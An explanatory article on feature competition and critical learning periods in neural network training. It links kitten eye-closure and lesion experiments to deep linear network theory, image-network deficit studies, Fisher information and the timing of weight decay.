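# Feature competition between data sources in neural network training

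## What it means for sources to compete, and the animal experiments that raised the question

Feature competition is an effect in the training of neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, in which learning from one source of information slows or stops learning from another. A network that labels video clips, for instance, may receive both pictures and sound. Often either would be enough, since a barking dog is easy to recognise by eye or by ear. Which source the network comes to rely on depends partly on the data and partly on the order of events, and this reliance can persist after the conditions that produced it have ended. Neuroscientists found something similar in the 1960s, when they closed one eye of young kittens and useful sight in that eye did not come back after they opened it.

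### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after a simple nonlinear step such as setting negative values to zero. The number of layers is the network's *depth*. The numbers that an inner layer produces for an input are the network's *representation* of that input. A *feature* is a pattern in the input, such as an edge or the pitch of a bark, that the network learns to represent and use for its output. A *source* is any distinguishable supply of training signal, such as one of two eyes, a soundtrack or a body of text.

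Training uses examples paired with correct answers, called *targets*. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which gives how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The *learning rate* sets the size of these moves.

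The smallest useful case has one layer and two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the target is t. The part of the target that the network does not yet explain is the *residual*:

r = t − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂

If the loss is half the average squared residual, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw₁ = η⟨r x₁⟩ and Δw₂ = η⟨r x₂⟩

where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets stand for an average over the examples. The same r appears in both. Once it reaches zero, neither weight moves, however informative its input may be.

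Whether the two inputs get in each other's way here depends on their overlap. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, worked through the case of inputs that are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance. With the variance set to 1, ⟨r x₁⟩ reduces to ⟨t x₁⟩ − w₁. The other weight has dropped out, so removing the second source changes nothing about learning from the first. (They also showed that adding a layer which both sources share ends this independence.)

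Suppose that both inputs are exact copies of the target, scaled so that ⟨t²⟩ = 1. Each weight then moves by η(1 − w₁ − w₂), and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives a perfect answer. Starting from zero, both weights climb to 0.5. But if we hold w₂ at zero for a while, as if something blocked the second source, w₁ climbs to 1 alone. When we then release w₂, it stays at zero. The second source still predicts the target perfectly, but there is no residual left for it to reduce.

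### Two meanings of strength, two kinds of lock-in

The strength of a source is how fast it can drive learning, and it can come from two things. One is correlation with the target, here the average product ⟨t x⟩. Statisticians usually divide this by the spread of both quantities. Without that division, a fainter copy of the same signal counts as weaker. Suppose the second input in the example is a copy of the target at half size. If both weights start at zero, w₂ grows half as fast as w₁, and training ends at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4. The first source then supplies four fifths of the output and the second one fifth, although either could have produced all of it alone.

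A source can also be strong because its weights have a head start, either by chance at initialization or because the source was available earlier. In a one-layer network, a head start only uses up some of the residual. In a deeper network, it also speeds up learning, because the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the weights in the other layers along the same route. The two kinds of strength can favor different sources, so a poor source that arrived early may limit learning from a better one that arrived late. They also call for different remedies, since resetting the weights removes a head start but doesn't change the correlations in the data.

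Lock-in, the persistence of what a network learned early despite later data that favour something else, can also mean two things. The network may compute the wrong function, so that its answers stay worse than they would have been without the early disturbance. Or it may compute the right function but store it in only one place, like the network with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. An ordinary accuracy test cannot detect this second kind of lock-in, but covering the first source reveals it immediately. Kleinman and colleagues made the same distinction with a human example. People with misaligned eyes (strabismus), or with poor vision in one eye from early life (amblyopia), can do most tasks as well as anyone because either eye alone provides enough information, but their neurons may process signals from one eye or the other and not from both together.

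### One eye closed, then both

The experiments behind this vocabulary began at Harvard Medical School, where the neurophysiologists Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel stitched shut the eyelids of kittens. A closed lid lets diffuse light through but no shapes. They started with one eye so that the other could serve as a control, Wiesel (1981) recalled in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*. After three months the animals were blind in the closed eye, and most cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process vision, responded only to the eye that had stayed open. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) reports from the 1963 results that 84 percent of these cells normally respond to either eye, but that very few responded to the deprived eye after early closure. Three months of closure in an adult cat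 had no effect.

The adult result came from a single animal. In *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, Hubel and Wiesel (1970) then closed one eye at different ages to find out when animals were susceptible. Susceptibility began suddenly near the start of the fourth week, stayed high for some weeks and had gone by about the end of the third month. Later work extended the declining end of this critical period to roughly a year, though Mitchell and Maurer point out that it used few animals.

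In 1965, Wiesel and Hubel found that an eye kept far more of its influence on the cortex when both eyes had been closed than when it alone had been closed. After three months with both eyes closed, 73 percent of the cells they recorded still responded, and 41 percent responded normally (*Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens*). Disuse alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of closing one eye. If connections, especially young ones, withered only because they carried no useful signal, each eye would have lost as much influence when both were closed as when it alone was closed, and the cortex would have hardly responded to anything.

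Closing both eyes also harms vision. Mitchell and Maurer note that these kittens, too, seem blind at first, and more than a quarter of the cells in the 1965 count were silent. But unless the deprivation is very long, they recover better acuity than kittens regain in a single deprived eye. In people born with cataracts, however, some higher visual abilities are worse when both eyes were affected than when only one was. Mitchell and Maurer cite measurements in which the threshold for seeing the direction of moving patterns was 1.5 times normal after a cataract in one eye and 4.9 times normal after cataracts in both. Disuse therefore does damage even without competition, and the case for competition rests on acuity and on the primary visual cortex.

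The recovery study also shows that an animal can appear to see normally with both eyes open while relying on only one, a deficit that is revealed by testing each eye separately. One kitten had its right eye closed until three months of age and then lived with both open. When its left eye was covered, it bumped into furniture and slid down off a chair, feeling its way with its forepaws. When the left eye was uncovered, it promptly jumped to the floor.

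In four other kittens, Wiesel and Hubel closed the good eye when they opened the deprived one, to force the kittens to use the deprived eye, but this did not help. In one kitten, after three months, 45 of the 54 cells they recorded still responded only to the eye that was now closed. The other nine responded to the open eye, eight of them abnormally.

### A lesion that removed the rival

Comparing animals with one eye closed to animals with both closed leaves some room for doubt, because groups raised so differently may differ in other ways. The anatomist R. W. Guillery found a comparison within a single animal. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a layered relay. Each layer serves one eye, and the layers are aligned so that cells for the same spot in the visual field face each other. Only one eye can see the outer edge of the field, so cells for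 that region have no counterpart from the other eye.

Guillery and a colleague reported in 1970 that, in kittens with one closed eye, relay cells serving the closed eye stayed small wherever they faced cells of the open eye. At the outer edge, where they faced none, they grew to normal size. To test whether edge cells were just hardier, Guillery made an artificial edge in the middle of the field in 1972. He damaged a small spot in the retina of the open eye, which silenced the rival input for that patch alone. Relay cells of the closed eye that served the same patch grew normally, while those around it were stunted as usual.

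This comparison is persuasive because it holds so much constant. The cells inside and outside the patch belonged to the same animal, served the same closed eye and had gone without patterned vision for the same time at the same age. If disuse caused the harm, it should have affected all of them equally. They differed in whether they faced a working rival, and the harm varied with that difference. Guillery reasoned that if the open eye does the harm, closing both eyes should spare the relay. To test this, Guillery (1973), in *The effect of lid suture upon the growth of cells*, compared eight kittens raised with both eyes shut with seven normal ones and found little if any effect on cell growth.

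But cell size is an indirect measure. Guillery did not measure in 1972 whether the deprived eye had kept its connections or its sight in that one spot, although his result is sometimes retold as if he had shown this. The evidence came two years later in *Behavioral, electrophysiological and morphological studies of binocular competition*, in which Sherman, Guillery and colleagues (1974) raised cats with one eye sutured and a lesion in the other, and tested behaviour and cortical responses as well as cell growth. They found that damage to one eye had partly protected the other. Within the patch opposite the lesion, the cats turned towards objects shown to the deprived eye, and cortical cells responded to that eye. Elsewhere in the region that both eyes share, the cats did not respond to objects shown to the deprived eye.

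Clinical cases suggest that the competition can continue long after childhood. Mitchell and Maurer report that some adults with amblyopia who lose the use of their good eye begin to see better with the weak one. This suggests that the weak eye's connections were there and that input from the good eye had been suppressing them.

Competition between eyes resembles competition between network inputs in which input wins and when, but the experiments don't show that the mechanism is the same. In a network, the sources share a residual. Wiesel explained the competition between eyes by the timing of activity at single cells, where a cell keeps both inputs if they are active together. Monkeys with a surgically induced squint fit this account. Both eyes were open and active but pointed in different directions, and cells that respond to both eyes almost disappeared. Three of four such monkeys kept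 normal acuity in each eye and lost only the ability to fuse the two images.

### Age or history

Competition explains which eye wins, but it does not by itself explain why the result becomes so hard to reverse. The usual explanation is chemical. As an animal matures, its brain becomes less *plastic*, or less able to change its connections. The critical period opens as inhibitory neurons mature. Later, various molecules limit plasticity, including proteins in the insulation of nerve fibres and in the nets that form around inhibitory cells. Severin and Kirkwood (2026), in *Tuning excitatory input to fast-spiking parvalbumin-positive interneurons*, regard the trigger for the period's onset as well established but its end as less clear. They propose that it ends when the excitatory inputs onto certain inhibitory cells can no longer change. Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte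 glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity*, found another brake on plasticity in mice. Exposure to light activates a stress-hormone receptor in astrocytes, a type of support cell, which helps them mature.

Plasticity does decline with age, and experimenters can shift the timing. Raising kittens in darkness from birth delays both the rise and the fall of susceptibility. It is harder to establish whether this decline explains all of the persistence of the damage, because an older animal's connections have also had more time to settle. Wiesel and Hubel saw this problem in 1965, writing that either lost connections cannot properly re-form or the animals were too old by the time the eye was reopened. They could not easily separate the two explanations, because producing the damage takes a month or two of a short critical period. Later experiments had the same problem. In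 monkeys, switching which eye was closed reversed the damage completely at five and a half weeks of age, by half at eight weeks and not at all after nine and a half months. But as Mitchell and Maurer point out, most of these monkeys had lost the use of the first eye within days of birth, so the older ones had also been deprived for longer.

An artificial network can be used to separate the two, because it has no biochemistry and the rule that changes its weights can stay exactly the same throughout training. If blocking a source early in training has a lasting effect in such a network, and blocking it later does not, then a critical period does not require declining plasticity, though declining plasticity may still play a role in brains.

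Networks have some near-equivalents of ageing, which such a test has to exclude. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, list several: engineers often lower the learning rate during training, some units can freeze at zero output, and gradients can shrink to almost nothing as they pass through many layers. They therefore removed the nonlinear steps and kept the learning rate constant. Their experiments included a simulation of Guillery's lesion.

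## 2013 to 2022: in deep linear networks the stronger signal is learned first

A *deep linear network* is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps between them. Multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix, so the network can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but it learns differently. Comparing it with a one-layer network therefore isolates the effect of depth on learning, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly.

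### One layer, where sources do not interact

The theory usually assumes *whitened* inputs, which have been rescaled and recombined so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. In the earlier example, two copies of the same signal competed for one residual because they overlapped. Whitening removes this overlap by merging the copies into a single input. If sources still affect each other's learning after whitening, the effect must come through the weights they share.

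Take a one-layer network with several inputs and several outputs, and let s be the average product of one input with one target. The weight w between them follows

τ dw/dt = s − w

where τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate (halving the rate doubles τ). The equation describes *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. No other weight appears in it. If w starts at zero, the solution is

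w(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ))

and w gets halfway to its final value at t = τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, whatever s is. A weight with a larger s grows faster but also has further to go, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Kleinman and colleagues showed this independence for uncorrelated inputs. Disabling a source removes one column from the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets and leaves the equations for the other columns unchanged.

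### Splitting a task into modes

The simplest deep linear network has two layers of weights with a *hidden layer* of units between them. The equations for how its weights change during training depend on each other and contain products of up to three weights. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) separated these equations into independent ones. They began with the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets, with one row for each target and one column for each input. *Singular value decomposition*, a standard procedure in linear algebra, rewrites this matrix as a sum of *modes*. Each mode consists of a pattern across the inputs, a pattern across the outputs, and a *singular value*, or strength, that measures how strongly the two patterns go together.

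*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a network that receives the name of a living thing (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output its properties. One mode separates animals from plants. Its input pattern is positive for canary and salmon and negative for oak and rose, and its output pattern is positive for moving and negative for having roots. Weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. The animal–plant mode has a larger singular value because it accounts for more of the data.

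Modes and sources are different things. One mode can draw on several sources, and one source can take part in several modes.

### The S-shaped curve

Within a single mode, the network reduces to two numbers. One, b, is the strength of the connection from the mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and the other, c, is the strength of the connection from there to its output pattern. Their product a = bc is the amount of the mode that the network has learned so far, and training moves it towards s:

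τ db/dt = c(s − a)

τ dc/dt = b(s − a)

The factor s − a is the residual, as in one layer. What depth adds is the factor in front of it, the weight in the other layer. While b and c are both close to zero, neither can grow quickly, however large the residual is. If they start out equal, which is roughly true for small random weights, the two equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply. With a starting value a₀, the solution is

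a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The curve is S-shaped. It stays almost flat for a while, rises steeply and then levels off at s. During the flat stretch, a grows roughly as a₀e^(2st/τ), so it doubles three times as often in a mode of strength 3 as in a mode of strength 1. Setting a = s/2 gives the time at which the network is halfway there:

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 3 is half learned at about 0.95τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 2.30τ. At 1.5τ, the network has learned 96 percent of the stronger mode and 17 percent of the weaker one. A one-layer network would have learned 78 percent of each mode by then.

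Smaller starting weights and additional layers both widen the gap. Saxe and colleagues derived an equation for deeper chains too, which for three layers of weights becomes τ da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a). Solving these equations gives the following halfway times, in units of τ:

| Network | Mode of strength 3 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, starting from zero | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two layers, a₀ = 0.01 | 0.95 | 2.30 |
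| Two layers, a₀ = 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 |
| Three layers, a₀ = 0.01 | 1.35 | 3.77 |

The two-layer formula includes both kinds of strength from the previous section. The correlations in the data determine s, and a₀ is the head start in the weights. A head start can make up for a weaker correlation. If the mode of strength 1 starts at 0.13 instead of 0.01, it gets halfway at 0.95τ, at the same time as the mode of strength 3.

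Earlier training can give a network a head start of this kind. Saxe and colleagues first trained each layer of a five-layer linear network to reproduce its own input, then trained the whole network to classify handwritten digits. It learned the digits faster than a network that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent on the first stage. According to their analysis, the first stage strengthens the main patterns of variation in the inputs, which helps if the task's modes have similar input patterns to these, as they approximately did for the digits.

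Because the network learns the strongest modes first, its answer to a particular question can get worse before it gets better. In the 2018 example, the network for a time increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly. The first two modes it learns raise this prediction, and only the third, which separates birds from fish, lowers it. A one-layer network learns all the modes together, and Saxe and colleagues proved that it never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

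### How far the rule holds

The exact solution holds only if the weights start out aligned with the modes and each mode has its own direction among the hidden units. From any other start the modes interfere, because a term in the full equations pushes different modes apart in the hidden layer, and this slows learning. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights, along with a nonlinear one, on 32 inputs with a tree-like structure of categories. The formula approximated both reasonably well, though they cautioned that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

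*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) dealt with the random start more directly, by analysing a network whose first layer starts with small random weights and whose second starts at zero. At first the loss barely changes, while the directions in the network turn towards the modes of the data. The network then learns the modes from strongest to weakest, and a mode of strength s emerges at a time of about (τ/2s) ln(1/ρ), where ρ sets the squared size of the starting weights. For small starting values this is nearly the same dependence as in the 2013 formula, so the special start used in 2013 seems to have simplified the analysis without causing the ordering.

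The rule also holds when training is noisier. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual method in practice, estimates each gradient from a few examples at a time. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports a simulation in which a six-layer network trained this way still learned in stages, but took longer over each mode. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a 2026 review of the field by Simon, Kunin and colleagues, lists several things that strengthen the bias towards strong modes, including small starting weights, greater depth and penalties on large weights. It also draws a close parallel with nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

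Starting with unequal layers can remove the ordering. If c starts out very large and b very small, c hardly changes and the training equation becomes τ da/dt = c²(s − a). This is the one-layer equation sped up by a factor of c², which is the same for every mode. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the whole range from balanced to very unequal layers. When the layers start balanced, the learning curves are S-shaped and the network learns the strongest mode first. As the initial imbalance grows, the curves become exponential, as in a shallow network, and the network learns all modes at the same rate.

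Which feature is "stronger" also depends partly on the optimizer, even when the data are identical. Muon, an optimizer that developers have used for language models such as DeepSeek-V4, adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has about the same size in every direction. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, showed that a simplified version makes all the modes of a two-layer linear network grow at the same speed. The weak modes then finish first because they have less far to grow. They also trained a nonlinear network on images of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. The network relied more on the shape of the digit when trained with stochastic gradient descent and more on the pixel when trained with Muon.

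### A weak source can learn from a strong one's progress

The modes described so far are learned independently, but sources that predict the same target share a mode and can then be learned faster together.

Suppose two whitened inputs have correlations of 3 and 1 with a single target output. The correlation matrix has only one row, (3, 1), and so only one mode. Its strength is √(3² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.16, and its input pattern contains both sources in the ratio 3 to 1. With a₀ = 0.01, the mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.91τ, and the weights of both sources reach half their final values at the same time. If we remove the strong source, the remaining mode has strength 1, and the weak source's weight takes 2.30τ to reach half its final value. This is about two and a half times as long, although the weak source's correlation with the target hasn't changed.

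We can see why by looking at one hidden unit. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights from the two inputs to the unit, and c the weight from the unit to the output:

τ dw₁/dt = c(3 − cw₁)

τ dw₂/dt = c(1 − cw₂)

τ dc/dt = w₁(3 − cw₁) + w₂(1 − cw₂)

Neither of the first two equations contains the other source's weights, so the sources don't compete for a residual here. But both equations contain c. The strong source makes c grow early, and the larger c also scales up the weak source's gradient. The weak source speeds up the strong one too, but much less, with the strong source getting halfway at 0.91τ instead of 0.95τ.

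All of this depends on the two sources sharing a target. If each input predicted a different output, with the same correlations of 3 and 1, there would be two separate modes, and in the exact solution the weak source would take 2.30τ to learn with or without the strong one. "Strongest first" therefore applies to modes, and a source that is weak by itself can still be among the first the network learns to use if it is part of a strong mode.

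### Dropping one of eight sensors

Kleinman and colleagues applied the solution to a larger case with eight input sensors and five outputs. The fifth output has a correlation of 3 with the third sensor, 1 with the eighth, and none with the other six. The third sensor also has a correlation of 3 with the first output, which depends weakly on two other sensors. They compared the learning curves with all eight sensors to the curves after dropping the third.

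Without the third sensor, the network hardly learned to use the eighth at first. In a one-layer network, the curves for the eighth sensor were identical with and without the third.

The size of the effect follows from their correlation matrix. With all the sensors present, three modes contribute to the eighth sensor's final weight to the fifth output. The strongest, at about 4.42, supplies 47 percent, a mode of strength 1.57 supplies 20 percent, and one of strength 1 supplies the remaining 33 percent. Without the third sensor, a mode of strength 1 supplies the whole weight. If every mode starts at 0.01, the weight reaches 49 percent of its final value by time τ with all the sensors present. Without the third, it reaches only 7 percent by then and takes until 2.30τ to get halfway.

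Kleinman and colleagues describe this as inhibition, but the eighth sensor has lost the support it got from the third sensor through the hidden layer, rather than being suppressed. Guillery found the opposite in kittens, where silencing part of the open eye protected the cells of the closed one. A single chain of layers with whitened inputs therefore explains how sources can depend on each other, but it does not reproduce the competition between two eyes. A model of that competition needs sources that can substitute for each other, such as separate pathways that can each learn the same signal.

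The setback is also temporary. In the deep linear network, the weight of the eighth sensor still reaches its correct value, only late. Saxe and colleagues drew on a 1989 analysis by Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik that explains why. The loss of such a network has no valleys above the best solution where training could get stuck. Any other point where the gradient is zero is a *saddle point*, from which at least one direction still leads downhill. The flat stretches of the S-shaped curves are periods when the network is near such a point.

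If a task has two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, a network with a single hidden unit can keep only one of them. It might learn the weaker mode first if that mode has a large head start. But this does not lock in the weaker mode, because that solution is a saddle point, and any trace of the stronger mode in the weights will grow and eventually replace it.

"Eventually" can still be a long time, and a network whose training stopped at time τ would barely use the eighth sensor. The guarantee also covers only the function the network computes, not which route carries a signal when several could. Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee, and Kleinman and colleagues found that an early deficit in one source can have permanent effects in image networks.

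## 2017 to 2023: image networks that do not recover from early damage to their input

A *deficit* is a temporary degradation or blocking of a source during training. A *critical learning period* is a stage of training when a deficit does lasting harm, although the same deficit does little harm later. Achille, Rovere and Soatto were the first to report such periods in artificial networks, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They degraded whole images, so the network had no undamaged source to use instead. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later degraded only one half of each image and measured which half the network used afterwards.

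### Blurred images at the start of training

Achille and colleagues mostly used a *convolutional network*, which slides small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position to detect a pattern. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as birds and aeroplanes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each training image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which keeps the rough layout but destroys the detail. After a certain number of *epochs*, or passes through the training images, they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more epochs. Every network was therefore trained on at least as many sharp images as one trained without blurring.

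Networks that kept the blur beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs were much less accurate, with up to three times the normal error. Because longer blur also ended later, this experiment couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of timing. Achille and colleagues therefore fixed the length at 40 epochs and varied the start. The blur did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blur that started much later did little or no harm.

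They compared this curve with one from kittens that had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages, and the shapes are very similar. But the kittens also had an open eye, while the network had only one input. The similarity is therefore in the timing of vulnerability, and is not evidence about whether a rival source is involved.

The learning rate could produce part of the pattern. It fell by 3 percent per epoch, so by epoch 100 it was at about 5 percent of its starting value. A rate that low limits both the damage from a late deficit and the repair after a late switch to sharp images. A falling rate isn't necessary for a critical period, since one also appeared with a fixed rate, though it lasted longer. But that fixed rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reset the rate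 to its high starting value after the blur, and the gap nearly closed. "Permanent" damage here therefore means only damage that 160 epochs at low rates did not repair.

Achille and colleagues ran other controls that ruled out some simpler causes. They found a critical period in a network without convolutions that learned handwritten digits, and when training with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradients. They also found one in ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that help gradients reach the early layers. The period was sharper there than in the plain network, so vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause. Adding layers increased the damage.

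Gradient noise may also matter. In a small replication on the forum LessWrong, kave and Baker compared training with 64 and 128 images per gradient step, where using fewer images makes each step noisier. The blur had to last 120 to 160 epochs to lower final accuracy to about 77 percent with 64 images per step, but only 80 to 100 epochs with 128.

### What the network learns from a deficit

Some drastic changes to the data left no lasting damage. Achille and colleagues began training with all the images upside down, or with the labels randomly reassigned so that every bird might be labeled a truck. Once they restored the original data, the networks quickly reached normal accuracy. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures at every scale, and new labels only require changes near the network's output.

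Replacing the images with random noise did cause lasting damage, but less than blur did. If a deficit harmed the network only through missed training on clear photographs, noise should do more damage, since blurred images carry some information about the photographs and noise carries none. According to Achille and colleagues, blur does more damage because it trains the network to classify without fine detail, which the network later has to undo, while noise teaches it nothing about photographs that would need undoing.

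The filters in the first layer fit this explanation. After normal training, many of them respond to fine patterns. After training on blurred images, they are all smooth, and they stay smooth if the switch to sharp images comes too late. We can think of coarse and fine patterns as two sources within the same image. Blur makes the network learn the coarse patterns first, and the features built on them may leave too little residual for it to learn the fine patterns well. The whole-image experiment would then be a case of competition, but Achille and colleagues did not test it as one.

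Early blur can also help. Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, started with strongly blurred images and reduced the blur in steps over the first fifth of training. This slightly lowered accuracy on clean images but reduced average error on images with other kinds of corruption, such as noise or fog, by up to 8.3 percent. They argue that the critical-period account is incomplete because it covers only accuracy on clean images.

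Their method also kept mixing blurred images into later training, about one in five for CIFAR-10, so the benefit doesn't come from the early epochs alone. They added this step because the networks otherwise soon became bad at recognising blurred images again. Early training on blurred images can thus leave a lasting weakness with sharp images, even though the ability to recognise blurred ones fades.

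### Fisher information

To see what changes inside a network during a critical period, Achille and colleagues measured how much its outputs depend on its weights. For each image x, the network gives a probability p(y|x) to each class y. The *Fisher information* of a single weight w is

F = ⟨(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²⟩

where the average runs over the images and over classes drawn from the network's own probabilities. If we change the weight by a small amount δ, the output probabilities move by about ½Fδ², as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A weight with low Fisher information can change, or even disappear, with little effect. For a whole layer or network, Achille and colleagues added up the values for all the weights.

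During normal training, this total rose steeply and then fell while accuracy continued to improve slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. They interpret the rise as the network memorising information about the data, and the fall as the network discarding redundant connections. They argue that the network can no longer move its resources between layers after that.

The layer-by-layer results support the last step. In normal training, the middle layers held most of the Fisher information. With blurred images, the top layers held more, and switching to sharp images at epoch 100 hardly changed this distribution. After an earlier switch, the layers partly reorganised. Turning the images upside down, which does no lasting harm, did not affect the distribution.

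The fall in total Fisher information is harder to interpret, because it can reflect growing certainty without any loss of connections. Suppose a network with a single weight w gives "bird" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and "not a bird" the rest. Its Fisher information is F = p(1 − p). At w = 0, the network is undecided, with p = 0.5 and F = 0.25. At w = 4, it is almost certain, with p ≈ 0.98 and F ≈ 0.018. Increasing w from 0 to 4 therefore strengthens the connection but reduces the Fisher information by a factor of 14.

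### Regularization also has a critical period

A network can have a critical period for something other than a data source. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied *regularization*, which covers techniques that help a network do well on new examples. Two such techniques are *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and *data augmentation*, which here means training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

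Golatkar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found that stopping either weight decay or data augmentation after about 100 epochs did not reduce accuracy. But when weight decay began only at epoch 50, the final test error was 7 percent instead of 5. They also tried applying weight decay for just 50 epochs. Compared with training without weight decay, this raised final accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when it started at epoch 0, 1.39 points at epoch 25, and only 0.24 points at epoch 50. Data augmentation helped about equally whenever it was applied.

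The late weight decay still changed the networks' weights considerably, so they were not stuck when it began. They moved to different solutions, but these were no more accurate. It is unclear whether this depends on a falling learning rate, because training at a constant rate of 0.001 gave almost twice the usual test error and an inconclusive result.

High Fisher information is not in itself a sign of good or bad learning. In these experiments, weight decay raised the early peak in Fisher information, and networks with higher peaks ended up more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. But in the blur experiments, the damaged networks had higher Fisher information.

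Training without weight decay early on does lasting harm, but weight decay supplies no information about the images, so this harm can't come from one data source displacing another. A critical period by itself is therefore not evidence of competition between sources.

The most sensitive period can also come after the first epochs. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small *transformers*, networks that split their input into pieces and let the representation of each piece draw on the others. The networks had to apply two learned rules in succession, in pairs that did not appear together in training. With weight decay only in the first quarter of training, accuracy was 15 percent, no better than chance. With weight decay only during an equally long period in the middle, accuracy reached up to 93 percent, as high as with weight decay throughout.

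In language models, which learn to predict the next word or word fragment of a text, early weight decay does help. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, trained models with 162 million to 3.4 billion weights. In models with up to 1.4 billion, a period of weight decay early in training improved the final loss, while the same period starting 60 percent of the way through made it worse. The benefit could take a long time to appear. In one run with a longer period, the decay ended 44 percent of the way through training. At that point the model, which had 1.4 billion weights, was well behind one trained without weight decay, and it overtook that model only at 73 percent.

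Arefin and colleagues traced much of this delayed effect to the size of the weights. Muon's updates have a roughly fixed size, so they change smaller weights proportionally more, and the weights stayed smaller long after the decay had ended. In two smaller models, resetting the size of the weights at that point removed most of the benefit. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that weight decay produces its gain early, by keeping the steps larger, but that the gain becomes visible only when the learning rate falls at the end. An early intervention can therefore have a lasting effect through the size of the weights as well as through the features they encode.

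### One sharp half and one blurred half

In a 2023 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Kleinman and colleagues built a network with two input branches, analogous to two eyes. They cut each CIFAR-10 image down the middle and fed each half into its own branch, a copy of the early layers of a ResNet-18. The network adds the outputs of the two branches, and the remaining layers process the sum. For the first part of training, they blurred the right half by reducing its resolution fourfold, as in the whole-image experiment. They then trained for another 180 epochs with both halves sharp. The halves are equally informative on average, so any lasting preference for one must come from the early blurring.

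The longer the deficit, the less accurate the final network was, and deeper networks lost more. To find out what had happened inside, Kleinman and colleagues measured how strongly each unit in the last layer before the output responded to each half. They held the left half fixed, fed in many different right halves and computed the variance of the unit's output, V(right). They then swapped the roles to get V(left). The *Relative Source Variance* of the unit is

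RSV = (V(right) − V(left)) / (V(right) + V(left))

It ranges from −1, for a unit that responds only to the left half, to 1, for a unit that responds only to the right.

As an example, let each half contain a single number, a on the right and b on the left. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Five possible units then have these values:

| Output of the unit | V(right) | V(left) | RSV |
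|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2a + b | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| a + 3b | 1 | 9 | −0.8 |
| b | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A value of 1 or −1 shows that a unit ignores one half completely. A value of 0 is less informative because it doesn't distinguish the unit that multiplies a and b from the unit that adds them. The multiplying unit detects whether a and b match, which can't be determined from either half alone.

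Without a deficit, the trained network's units clustered around 0, meaning they responded about equally to both halves of the image. After a long enough deficit, they clustered around −1, meaning they responded only to the left half, which had been sharp all along. They still did so after 180 epochs of training with both halves equally sharp.

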